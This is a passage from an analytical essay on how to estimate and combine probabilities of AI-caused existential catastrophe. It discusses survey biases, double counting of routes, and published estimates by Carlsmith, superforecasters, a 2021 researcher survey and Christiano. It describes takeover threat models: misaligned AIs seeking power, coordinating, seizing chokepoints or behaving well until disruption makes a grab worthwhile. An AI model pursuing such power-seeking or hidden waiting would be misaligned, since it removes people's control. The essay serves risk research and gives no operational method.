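The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. They gave much lower probabilities to the last three. They thought it fairly likely that people will build dangerous systems, but very unlikely that those systems will permanently take power. As Carlsmith pointed out, their figure for the last premise is partly an ethical judgment about how bad a future without human control would be. An estimate of disempowerment alone excludes that figure and comes to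 0.5%.

When Good Judgment asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the median answer was 1%, about five times the product. This looks like the multiple stage fallacy at work. The direct figure is even higher than the 0.5% for disempowerment, although every catastrophe on these premises includes disempowerment. But a gap of this kind can appear when every single forecaster multiplies correctly, as in this invented example with two premises:

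| Forecaster | Premise 1 | Premise 2, given premise 1 | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The medians for the premises multiply to 4%, but the median of the three totals is 18%. A and B each think one premise is likely, though not the same one, and taking the median premise by premise discards both of their high answers. The product of the medians can also be too high. If A had said 10% and 90%, B 50% and 50%, and C 90% and 10%, the medians would multiply to 25%, but the median total would be only 9%.

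So the fivefold gap alone doesn't show that the superforecasters failed to assume the earlier premises. Testing that would require comparing each person's direct answer with the product of their six answers. Good Judgment did ask the forecasters whether their own product differed much from what they would have said directly, and in which direction. Other surveys could easily ask the same question.

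The 1% is also easy to quote too broadly. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from out-of-control artificial general intelligence, if such AI exists by 2070. That question covers another 130 years and doesn't require Carlsmith's premises, so the two answers may well be compatible.

### How a list changes the answers

In the classic experiment on lists, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, *Fault Trees*) studied how people judge a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. One version had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and said how many belonged under each branch. Another group of mechanics did the same with a diagram missing three of the main branches.

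The missing causes should all have gone under "all other problems", but that branch grew by only about half as much as it should have. As an invented example, suppose the mechanics with the full diagram assigned 30 cars to the three branches the other group didn't see and 8 to "all other problems". The other group should then have assigned 38 to "all other problems", but would have assigned only 23 and put the remaining 15 under causes still on the page. People who weren't mechanics did considerably worse.

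These cars had all already failed, so the total was always 100, and the experiment shows a bias in how people divide a total. A forecaster who has to divide the risk of AI catastrophe between "a single dominant system" and "other" will therefore probably give too much to the single system. If she then sees a longer list that includes chokepoints and gradual loss, the single system's share will tend to fall, even if she hasn't changed her mind. Surveys that ask researchers to divide the risk between named scenarios, as one did in 2021, may have the same bias. The experiment doesn't show which division is right, because that would require comparing the mechanics' answers with records of real breakdowns.

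Fischhoff and colleagues also found that varying the amount of detail in the diagram made little difference, so naming a route may matter more than describing it at length.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate missing causes: the causes don't come to mind, people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust the diagram to be complete. They found that the first was a broad threat to estimates of this kind and that the second sometimes added to the problem. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still assigned too little probability to the missing causes. AI researchers might do better than the public for the same reason, but unlike mechanics, who have seen many cars that wouldn't start, they have never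 seen an AI catastrophe.

Lists can also raise the total itself. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) holds that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In the theory, each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

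Dividing A into named parts, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to increase its support. The next table uses invented numbers for support. "AI catastrophe" starts at 10 and rises to 16 when somebody lists the routes to it. "No catastrophe" starts at 90 and rises to 130 when somebody lists the ways humanity could survive, such as a ban or success at alignment.

| Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Judged probability of catastrophe |
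|---|---|---|
| One phrase | One phrase | 10% |
| List of routes | One phrase | 15% |
| One phrase | List of ways to survive | 7% |
| List of routes | List of ways to survive | 11% |

In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, as predicted, listing the parts of an event raised its judged probability, and listing the parts of the alternative lowered it. Researchers have since found the first effect in judgments about patients' chances of survival, product failures and trial verdicts. A survey that lists five ways to lose control of AI and no ways to keep it could therefore raise respondents' estimates of the risk, while one that lists only ways to survive could lower them.

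Checking that the probabilities of "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" add up to 100% doesn't help much, because according to the theory they always do when there are only two options, as in every row of the table. The bias appears when people judge several parts separately and the sum exceeds the probability they gave for the whole. This doesn't always happen: Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments in which some probabilities added up to too much and others to too little, and they note earlier findings in which even two complementary options added up to less than 100%. A forecaster therefore can't correct for the effect by reducing every total that came from a list by a fixed percentage.

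Long lists also give high totals because many people are reluctant to write down anything below 1%. If they give at least that much to each of 20 routes that do not overlap, the total can't be less than 20%.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on AI catastrophe that gives half the forecasters a single question and the other half a list of routes, so the size of the effect there is unknown. A higher answer after seeing a list isn't always a mistake, because someone who had never thought of chokepoints may have good reason to raise her total after learning about them.

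### A procedure for asking

The evidence suggests a way of asking that at least makes these biases visible. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on AI forecasts.

1. Fix the event, the deadline and the rule for sorting futures into routes, for instance disempowerment by 2100, sorted by first irreversible step.
2. Ask for the total before the forecaster sees any list. It is better to ask in how many of 1,000 futures the event happens than to ask for a percentage, because Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking distorts judgments of frequency less.
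3. Ask how many of the 1,000 futures belong to each route, including "other". Before she answers for "other", ask her to think of two or three examples, since causes that don't come to mind tend to get too little.
4. Ask what would have to go right for people to keep their influence, so that the list doesn't cover only one side.
5. Ask for the total again, before anyone adds up the routes.
6. Show her the sum and ask her to explain any difference.

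Suppose a forecaster first estimates that AI causes a catastrophe in 80 of 1,000 futures. She then assigns 50 futures to a single dominant system, 35 to several systems, 10 to chokepoints, 25 to human misuse or war, 15 to gradual loss and 5 to "other". These add up to 140, but her second estimate of the total is 95.

She can explain the rise from 80 to 95, because she had never considered gradual loss and had treated those 15 futures as safe. When she rechecks the routes, she finds 20 futures that she counted under both a single system and several systems. Removing the duplicates lowers the sum to 120, which is still 25 more than her second total of 95. She can't explain that gap. It may come from the list itself, or from a second total that stayed too close to the first. She should publish the 80, the 95 and the corrected 120, and say that 25 futures remain unexplained.

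Multiplying every route by 80/140 to make the sum match her first answer would cut the single dominant system from 50 futures to 29, although nothing she said suggests that 50 was too many. It would also remove the increase for gradual loss, which was a real change of mind, and hide the double counting.

For a chain of premises, the same procedure means asking for the total, then the premises, then the total again. Before answering each premise, the forecaster should write a sentence or two about how the earlier ones came true, because that explanation should change her later numbers. If her direct total is well above the product, she can check whether a later probability is too low or whether her total includes catastrophes that the premises don't cover. She can also write out a chain for survival, as Soares suggested, and check whether the two results add up to about 100%. If one chain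 gives catastrophe 5% and the other gives survival 25%, at least one of them is wrong or leaves out a large share of possible futures.

People who give the total first may adjust their later answers to agree with it. With a large enough group, a researcher can ask half in the opposite order and give some a shorter list of routes. Comparing the groups would show how much the order and the list affect the answers, and would also supply the missing experiment.

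Researchers can't reliably add or multiply the medians of a group's answers. Suppose three forecasters each give 9% to a different route to catastrophe and nothing to the others. The median for every route is zero, but all three forecasters think catastrophe has a 9% chance. Researchers should therefore add up each person's routes, or multiply each person's premises, before taking the median across people.

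## Combining the routes and finding double counting

A forecaster can add her probabilities for each route to get her total, as long as no future is counted under two routes and every probability is a share of the same set of futures. Either condition can fail without any single probability looking wrong.

### The total with and without a dominant system

Let C be catastrophe, and let S mean that one AI system comes to dominate the others before humans lose power. Every catastrophe happens either with S or without it, so

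P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(not S) × P(C | not S)

Suppose S happens in 40 of 100 futures, and a quarter of those end in catastrophe, which makes 10. One in twenty of the other 60 also ends in catastrophe, which adds 3. The total probability of catastrophe is 13%.

Dropping the requirement for a dominant system would add 3 points to an estimate that included only P(S) × P(C | S), or 10%. It would add nothing to an estimate that never had the requirement, because that estimate would already be 13%. If the old estimate included takeovers by groups of AIs, which account for two of the three points, but left out a chokepoint, which accounts for the third, the forecaster should add only one point.

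A system can dominate other AIs without having taken anything from people. Its goals might be good, or its developers might still be able to switch it off, so P(C | S) can be well below 100%. A future in which a singleton forms only after humans have lost power counts as "not S" under the rule of the first irreversible step.

"Not S" also includes futures in which nobody builds dangerous AI at all. P(C | not S) is therefore much lower across all futures than across those in which misaligned AI is already doing damage. To avoid mixing the two, it helps to write the upstream premises into the formula. If U means that they all hold, then

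P(C) = P(U) × [P(S | U) × P(C | S and U) + P(not S | U) × P(C | not S and U)] + P(not U) × P(C | not U)

The last term covers catastrophes that can happen even if one of the upstream premises is false. Estimates that multiply premises usually leave it out.

### Overlapping routes

Forecasters often take their routes from several published lists that divide the risk differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes several of these lists. One includes misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance, while another includes bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI. If a service that everybody relies on fails and brings down the economy, that could count as a single point of failure, overreliance and a systemic risk at once.

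When two routes, A and B, overlap, the chance of at least one of them is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction removes the second count of futures that fit both. With three routes, a future that fits all of them gets counted three times and then subtracted three times, once for each pair, so it has to be added back:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

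(C stands for a third route here, not for catastrophe.)

Another of the lists has malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. A company racing a rival might skip its safety tests and release an AI that goes rogue, which fits three of the four labels. Suppose a forecaster gives rogue AIs 4%, an AI race 3% and organisational risks 2%. She thinks 2% of futures fit both rogue AIs and an AI race, 1% fit each of the other pairs, and 1% fit all three. Her total is 4 + 3 + 2 − 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 6%. Adding only the three original estimates would give 9%, because it would count some futures more than once.

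Often nobody knows how large the overlap is, but the total still has limits. It can't be lower than the most likely route or higher than the sum:

largest of P(A), P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

The total also can't exceed 100%. With the three labels above, it must be between 4% and 9%. If someone publishes a sum of overlapping routes, a reader can at least report the range.

Similar limits apply when several things all have to go wrong. If two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is between 0% and 10%, while the chance that at least one fails is between 10% and 20%. So it matters a good deal whether a catastrophe needs one failure or both. Barrett and Baum labelled two connections "AND/OR?" in their diagram of measures for giving an AI safe goals, because it is unclear which applies. Anyone who puts numbers into that part of the model should calculate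 it both ways.

### Shared causes

Two routes are independent if learning that one happened wouldn't change the probability of the other. Routes to AI catastrophe rarely are, because many of them depend on the same premises. For example, a takeover by a single AI, a takeover by a group of AIs, and the seizure of a chokepoint by a misaligned AI all require someone to build capable misaligned AI.

The routes also share causes at later stages. If safe methods take extra resources, as Carlsmith thinks they may, strong competition could lead to more careless deployment and leave cautious developers with weaker AI to defend themselves. That would raise the risk both from one dominant system and from many systems.

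*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the same problem for safeguards. Protections that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information. For example, an emergency shutdown team and a backup team might each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 1% of cases. If the only thing that could stop either team were the collapse of a phone network they shared, both would fail in 10% of cases.

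A shared cause therefore makes a catastrophe more likely if several safeguards must all fail, and less likely if any one of several routes is enough, as in the earlier example of the five developers.

Shared premises also affect how a forecaster should revise her numbers. If one system's behavior makes her more pessimistic about alignment, she should raise her probability of takeover by several misaligned AIs as well as by a single system, because both routes depend on alignment failing.

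### When one catastrophe prevents another

If humans permanently lose their influence in 2040, they can't lose it again in 2060. Statisticians call routes like these competing risks, because whichever happens first rules out the others, just as a fatal heart attack at 60 rules out dying of cancer at 80.

Suppose two routes each have a 1% chance of happening in any year in which humans still hold power, and never happen in the same year. Over 45 years, either route on its own would have a 36.4% chance of happening, and adding these gives 72.8%. But humans have a 98% chance of keeping power through each year, so the correct total is 1 − 0.98⁴⁵, or 59.7%. Each route comes first in about 29.9% of futures.

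Preventing one of the routes completely would lower the total from 59.7% to 36.4%, or about 23 points, even though that route accounted for nearly 30. The difference comes from futures in which people would escape one catastrophe and then suffer the other. Blocking a route would therefore lower the total by at most that route's share, unless doing so also made the other routes less likely.

The correction hardly matters when the probabilities are small. If an early route has a 3% chance, and a later one has a 2% chance as long as the early one hasn't happened, the total is 4.94% instead of the 5% given by adding them. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to estimate each later route's probability assuming humans still have their influence when it begins.

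Disasters that people survive are harder to account for, because they can raise or lower later risks. Carlsmith thinks a frightening failure could lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems, and notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. But he also describes misaligned AIs that behave well for years after deployment, until other misaligned AIs have disrupted society enough to make trying to gain power worth the risk.

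### A worked example

Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities for his first four premises multiply to 13.52%, which is the probability that misaligned AI does over a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying that by his 40% for disempowerment and 95% for existential catastrophe gives 5.1%.

He doesn't split the 40% according to whether one system dominates. The split below is invented and his total doesn't depend on it, but it shows where the percentage points would go.

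| Given premises 1 to 4 | Chance | Disempowerment if so | Existential catastrophe, as a share of all futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system dominates | 30% | 80% | 3.1% |
| No system dominates | 70% | 22.86% | 2.1% |
| All cases | 100% | 40% | 5.1% |

The top row comes from 13.52% × 30% × 80% × 95%, and the next from 13.52% × 70% × 22.86% × 95%. (The rounded figures add up to 5.2%, but the unrounded ones are 3.08% and 2.06%, which make 5.14%.)

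In 100 hypothetical futures where premises 1 to 4 hold, one system dominates in 30, and humans lose power in 24 of those. Humans also lose power in 16 of the other 70. Several competing systems take power in 10 of these 16, and in the other 6, an AI that doesn't dominate the others gains control of a chokepoint. After applying premise 6, competing systems account for 1.3% of all futures and chokepoints for 0.8%. These figures count only misaligned AI, so a company that used obedient AI to control the supply of chips would fall outside premises 4 and 5.

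Many other divisions would also fit Carlsmith's 40%. If one system dominated in only 10 of the hundred futures, and the risk in those were still 80%, a risk of 35.6% in the other 90 would also give 40%. The single-system route would then contribute 1.0 percentage points and the others 4.1. The total would still be 5.1%, so we can't tell from it alone how much of the risk depends on one system dominating.

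Carlsmith's discussion doesn't settle the division either. He thinks the ways AIs could gain power, such as hacking, money and control of automated factories, matter in roughly similar ways whether there is one dominant system or several. That may be a reason to set the two risks closer together than 80% and 22.86%, although he adds that more actors would make competition and cooperation more complicated.

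### Counting the other routes again

A forecaster who adds the 2.1% for the other routes to Carlsmith's 5.1% gets 7.2%, although his premise 5 already covers those routes.

She can find the mistake by working backwards. Dividing 7.2% by the 13.52% for premises 1 to 4 and the 95% for premise 6 gives 56%. For her new total to be right, humans would have to lose power in 56% of futures with that much damage, instead of 40%. If she hasn't become more pessimistic about those futures, she has counted some of them twice.

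She can also check the old premises against a short story about the route she wants to add. If premises 1 to 5 are all true in the story, the old estimate already covers it.

If her starting estimate had really been limited to a single system, it would have been 3.1%, and adding 2.1% would have been correct.

### Leaving out the upstream premises

If premises 1 to 4 hold, there is a 16% chance that humanity is disempowered through the other routes, and 95% of those cases are existential catastrophes, so the chance of catastrophe through these routes is 15.2%. Adding this directly to the 3.1% for a single system gives 18.3%, which is too high because premises 1 to 4 have only a 13.52% chance of holding. Multiplying 15.2% by 13.52% gives 2.1%, which is the correct figure to add.

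This mistake is easy to catch because a route that needs premises 1 to 4 can't be more likely than the 13.52% chance that all four are true. But if she had left out only premises 1 and 2, she would have got 4.0%, which doesn't look suspicious. To catch that, she has to write down what each number assumes, for example "15.2%, given premises 1 to 4".

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the other routes have a 2.1% share of all futures, that figure already includes the 13.52% factor, so multiplying by it again would wrongly reduce their share to 0.3%.

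Each new route should include only those of the four premises that it needs. For example, the route in which a human dictator has obedient AI doesn't need the premise that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage.

### Treating linked routes as independent

Suppose the forecaster instead asks how many of the 16 futures involve several AIs taking power and how many involve AI using a chokepoint, without saying that each future can have only one label. Each count is ten because both include the four futures in which several AIs take power by seizing chokepoints.

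Each label now applies to 1.28% of all futures. If she treats the labels as independent, she will expect both to apply in 1.28% × 1.28%, or about 0.016%, of futures. Subtracting this from the sum of the two shares gives her a total of 2.55%. The real overlap is 0.51%, about thirty times as large, so the correct total is 2.06%.

Most of the difference comes from the upstream premises, since the two labels can apply only in the same 13.52% of futures. But the labels are still linked within those futures, since independence would then predict an overlap of one future in a hundred rather than four. Perhaps AIs that can coordinate are also better at seizing a chokepoint.

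She can detect this error by asking how likely one label would be if she learned that the other applied. A chokepoint has a 1.28% probability before she learns anything. Once she knows that several AIs have taken power, the probability is 40%, because a chokepoint occurred in four of the ten futures. This increase shows that the labels are not independent.

The mistake adds only half a percentage point here, but in a calculation where both events had to happen, it would make the result thirty times too low.

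With routes that can't overlap, there is nothing to subtract, and she can simply add their probabilities.

### An increase that is real

In 86.48% of futures, at least one of premises 1 to 4 fails. Carlsmith's product includes no catastrophes from those futures. If the forecaster thinks gradual disempowerment has a 3% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe by 2070 in those futures, she should add 86.48% × 3%, or about 2.6 percentage points. Her total rises to about 7.7%.

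These futures differ a great deal, so the next table shows where the 3% comes from. The shares follow from Carlsmith's numbers, but the chances of gradual disempowerment are invented.

| First premise to fail | Share of all futures | Chance of gradual disempowerment | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 35% | 1% | 0.35 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 13% | 3% | 0.39 |
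| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 31.2% | 5% | 1.56 |
| 4. Misaligned power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 7.28% | 4% | 0.29 |
| Total | 86.48% | 3% on average | 2.6 |

Most of the increase comes from futures in which premise 3 is false. In those futures, companies can build capable AI that does what they want with little extra difficulty, and they may hand it a great deal of work and many decisions. In the 35% of futures without APS systems, gradual disempowerment would have to come from weaker AI. Someone who thinks that is impossible, but still estimates an average chance of 3% across all futures, would have to put the chance at about 5% in the other 65%.

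Even this increase could include some double counting. If the forecaster starts from Carlsmith's 5% plus the one or two percentage points he adds for power-seeking outside the premises, that total may already include some of her gradual futures.

She has also left out the futures where premises 1 to 4 hold but humans don't lose power to misaligned power-seeking, which make up 60% of the futures where those premises hold. Humans could still lose power gradually in these futures, and a 3% chance of that would add another 0.2 percentage points.

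### If a singleton becomes less likely

A forecaster who stops requiring that a single system dominate changes which futures the estimate counts, but need not change how probable any of those futures are. A forecaster can also learn that a single dominant system is less likely, and revise those probabilities, while keeping the requirement.

Suppose she learns that AI developers are likely to stay close together, and lowers her estimate of the chance of one system dominating from 30% to 10%. If nothing else changes, the chance of disempowerment given premises 1 to 4 becomes 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 22.86%, or 28.6%. Her total falls from 5.1% to 3.7%.

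| What the estimate counts | S has a 30% chance | S has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only catastrophes with one dominant system | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Catastrophes with or without one | 5.1% | 3.7% |

Someone who makes both changes at once goes from 3.1% to 3.7%. The net increase is small because the two changes partly offset each other. Dropping the requirement first adds 2.1 points, and the new belief then removes 1.5. In the opposite order, the new belief removes 2.1 points and dropping the requirement adds 2.6. A published revision should give at least one of the intermediate figures, so that readers can tell what changed and don't mistake the net increase for a small adjustment for multipolar risk.

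If the risks with and without a dominant system stay the same, the change in the total is

change in P(C) = change in P(S) × [P(C | S) − P(C | not S)]

Making a singleton less likely therefore raises the total only if catastrophe is more likely without one. This could be true if a clear leader had time to be careful while close rivals raced each other. For example, if the chance of disempowerment were 20% with a dominant system and 48.6% without one, the average would also be 40% when S has a 30% chance. Lowering the chance of S to 10% would then raise the total from 5.1% to 5.9%. If the two risks were equal, changing the chance of S would not affect the total.

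However, whatever makes a singleton less likely could also make the remaining futures more dangerous. In the main example, with S at 10%, the total would rise above 5.1% if the chance of disempowerment without a dominant system went from 22.86% to more than 35.6%. The upstream premises could also change. If having more developers raised premise 4 from 65% to 75%, the 3.7% would go back up to 4.2%.

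A conditional probability can rise while the total falls. Suppose a treaty stops the more cautious developers from building a dominant system, and only the most reckless still build one. The chance of disempowerment given S might rise from 80% to 100%, but with S at 10%, the total would be 3.9%, still below the original 5.1%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly notes that preventing the milder disasters can make the remaining ones look harder to recover from, even though the overall risk has fallen. Comparing P(S) × P(C | S) before and after a change is therefore safer than comparing P(C | S) alone.

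### Checking someone else's total

1. Check that every route uses the same event and deadline. A chance of extinction by 2100 can't be added to a chance of disempowerment by 2070.
2. Write next to each probability what it assumes, and multiply by any upstream premises that are missing.
3. For each added route, write a short story and check whether the old estimate already covers it.
4. Look for futures that fit two routes. Subtract the overlap, or give a range if its size is unknown.
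5. Compare each route with the premises it needs. It can't be more likely than they are.
6. Work backwards from the new total to the conditional probabilities it implies, and ask whether the forecaster would accept them.
7. Recalculate the total with the old value of P(S), to separate a change in what the estimate counts from a change in belief.

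## What published estimates show when split by route

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are single numbers that aren't split by route. *List of p(doom) values*, compiled by the campaign group PauseAI, counts an AI takeover, a new biological weapon, a social collapse after a cyberattack and a nuclear war caused by AI as doom. It also warns that people often leave out the time horizon. Axios describes more than one way AI might kill everyone, including an AI that helps build ever more powerful versions of itself, but gives only one figure or range for each person. Neither source shows whether someone who puts the risk at 20% thinks catastrophe requires a dominant system.

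A few people have published estimates split by route. Some give each route its own probability, so they can show whether extra routes raise the total. Others can't, because they assume that a catastrophe has happened and divide the probability among the routes that could have caused it.

### Dividing a fixed total

In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the one that had happened. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios". The survey was sent to 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 responded.

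| Scenario | What happens | Mean share |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | 18% |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Several AIs that seek influence fail catastrophically, and people die out or lose all influence | 16% |
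| War and misuse | People cause the catastrophe deliberately, with AI making it possible | 26% together |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

These answers record what specialists thought more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Even at the time, they couldn't have shown whether anyone's total estimate had risen. Suppose a researcher put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% in 2015, with 8 of the 10 points for "Superintelligence". By 2020 she might have thought of new routes and added 10 points for them, doubling her total to 20% and leaving "Superintelligence" with 8 of the 20 points. Or she might have kept her total at 10% and moved 4 points from "Superintelligence" to other routes, leaving it with 4 of the 10. Her survey answer for "Superintelligence" would be 40% in both cases.

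The same problem affects the survey's finding that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and his colleagues suggest that these researchers may have come to expect other scenarios to happen first, without finding fast progress or the scenario's other premises any less plausible. If respondents meant that the share of risk from "Superintelligence" had fallen, their estimates of the total risk could have risen or fallen. They were also recalling what they had believed years earlier.

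"Superintelligence" received 16%, but that doesn't mean the other 84% of the risk could arise without a singleton.

- The scenario is narrow. A single AI that took over slowly wouldn't fit it and might end up under "other". At least a few respondents who described their "other" scenarios gave variations on the named ones. If everything under "other" involved a single AI, the share for a single AI would be 41%.
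- A war or an act of misuse could leave one human dictator in charge of the world, which is also a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Including all of these cases would bring the share to 67%.
- Respondents said which scenario was to blame, but not what would have happened without it. If nobody could dominate the world, some of the futures under "Superintelligence" might still end in catastrophe by another route.

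So even if every respondent followed the descriptions exactly, a singleton could account for anywhere from about a sixth to two thirds of the risk in the survey. Some of the 18% for part 1 may not count as disempowerment as defined here, because people in that scenario lose only "some influence".

Clarke and his colleagues tried to keep the scenarios from overlapping. Part 1 excludes any future in which "Superintelligence" or part 2 also happens, and misuse excludes wars that wouldn't have happened without AI. But the descriptions don't make clear where a war between humans belongs if it gives several AIs the chance to take power. The researchers later listed overlap between scenarios as a limitation of the survey.

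They also defined the catastrophe very broadly, as one that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if somebody had built it in time. The researchers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases and accepted that the instructions should have said so. Respondents who didn't realize that such cases counted were dividing up a different event from those who did.

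The averages also hide strong disagreement. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a share of 70% or more, while a quarter of the answers for "Superintelligence" were 5% or lower. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Someone with no opinion who split the total evenly among the six options would give each about 17%, close to the averages for "Superintelligence" and both parts of "What failure looks like". Most respondents didn't answer this way, but if "Superintelligence" had appeared as two scenarios, one fast and one slow, the single-AI route might have received a larger total share.

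The published results are slightly inconsistent. In one account, the average for every named scenario is between 15% and 18%, so war and misuse should add up to at least 30%, but the reported total is 26%. This may be because the averages come from different groups of people, since respondents were supposed to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

### A total borrowed from Metaculus

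In March 2023, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) announced an Open Philanthropy essay contest. One of its questions was about the probability that, if somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system. AGI roughly means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work as well as people can.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry written in May 2023, puts the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at about 6%. It gives about the same probability for a catastrophe that people cause with AI they still control, for instance by using it to design a pandemic. Its estimates, listed below, all assume AGI by 2070.

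| | Loss of control | No loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Catastrophe people recover from | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any AI catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The 26% comes mostly from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. They also gave a 46% chance that, if a global catastrophe occurred, an AI failure would be the cause. Multiplying these gives 17%. The essay divides this by 65%, a separate model's probability of AGI by 2070, to get 26%.

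The essay's model divides a fixed 26% chance of AI catastrophe among different kinds, so adding a new kind would reduce the shares of the others. The total for existential catastrophes can still change, because about 63% of loss-of-control catastrophes in the model are existential, compared with 36% of the rest. If loss of control made up half of the 26%, for example, the existential total would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%, but only because a larger share of the catastrophes would be permanent.

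Dividing by 65% is correct only if every AI catastrophe in the Metaculus figure happens in a future with AGI by 2070. But Metaculus's questions ran to 2100 and didn't mention AGI. If 3 of the 17 percentage points came from futures without AGI by 2070, the result would be 14% divided by 65%, or about 22%.

The more serious problem is that the Metaculus users may not have included the catastrophes that the essay wants to add. They were choosing between AI and other causes, such as nuclear war and biological risks, and could easily have classed a nuclear war that obedient AI had made more likely as a nuclear catastrophe. The essay assigns part of the AI total to such wars, which reduces the share for loss of control, even though the total may never have included them. In the extreme case, all 26% would be loss of control. About 16% would then be existential, and the other routes would add to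 the total, which a method that starts with a fixed total can't show.

The essay also compares its 11.7% with a 12% estimate derived from Metaculus forecasts. It gets the 12% by multiplying 17% by 68%, the chance Metaculus users gave that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more. The two estimates are less close than they look because only the 11.7% assumes AGI by 2070. On the same assumption, the Metaculus figure would be 26% × 68%, or about 18%.

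The essay counts every mixed case as loss of control, so it doesn't count any catastrophe twice. One such case would be a misaligned AI damaging public debate so badly that people start a nuclear war.

The essay's loss-of-control category includes several stories with many AIs, such as Critch's story of automated companies that crowd people out. Using the 6.0% as the risk without a singleton would leave those stories out.

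The essay also divides AI catastrophes into 54% unipolar and 46% multipolar, a split that bears more directly on whether a singleton forms. "Unipolar" here means that one AI becomes unbeatable before a second reaches AGI. The 54% seems to be a mistake, because it is the unweighted average of four probabilities that apply to situations of unequal likelihood. Weighting each by the likelihood of its situation gives 50%.

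| Competition and speed of AI progress | Share of AI catastrophes | Chance of being unipolar | Unipolar share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense, fast | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Intense, slow | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Mild, fast | 12% | 75% | 9% |
| Mild, slow | 28% | 50% | 14% |
| All | 100% | | 50% |

Even the corrected figure doesn't give the share of the risk that depends on a singleton. It covers all AI catastrophes, including those people recover from, which make up more than half. The unipolar half includes cases in which the AI obeys humans, and the multipolar half could include some in which one AI defeats the others before people lose power. All the probabilities in the table are guesses made in the essay.

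### Christiano's estimates

Christiano published a list of his own probabilities in 2023. Their total can be higher because each applies to good futures as well as bad ones.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover by AI that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover by AI that other AIs build later | 7% |
| Extinction for reasons other than takeover | 9% |
| Some other permanent failure | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

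Christiano puts the probability of AI takeover at 22%, and his other two outcomes add 24 points. He defines takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people haven't managed to make those systems share human values or care much about helping. This could involve one AI or many, so the 22% already includes takeovers without a single dominant system. The other 24 points cover outcomes such as more destructive wars, terrorism, a permanent dystopia, or people driving themselves crazy during a time of rapid change. They are therefore not an estimate of the risk added by dropping the requirement that one system dominate.

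The four outcomes don't overlap, because Christiano counts only additional extinctions and failures after takeover. But he also gives a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of those 20 points. Adding the other 9 to his 22% chance of takeover gives a 31% chance of takeover or mass death.

The 9% for extinction is also slightly off, because it is his probability that more than half of humanity dies without a takeover. He assumed that extinction was about as likely. A war that killed most people wouldn't belong in the 46% if the survivors rebuilt.

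Christiano said that only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his work, and that he might give 33% one day and 66% the next. The exact size of the increase therefore means little. Still, his list shows that an estimate limited to takeover can leave out about half of the risk that the same person sees.

One reader responded with a similar split: 24% for takeover, 31% for doom of any kind and 36% for a good outcome. The remaining 33% went to futures outside these categories. Some of those could also be catastrophes, so the reader's total for catastrophe could be anywhere from 31% to 64%, a range wider than the 24% estimate for takeover.

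### Critch's split between sudden and gradual loss

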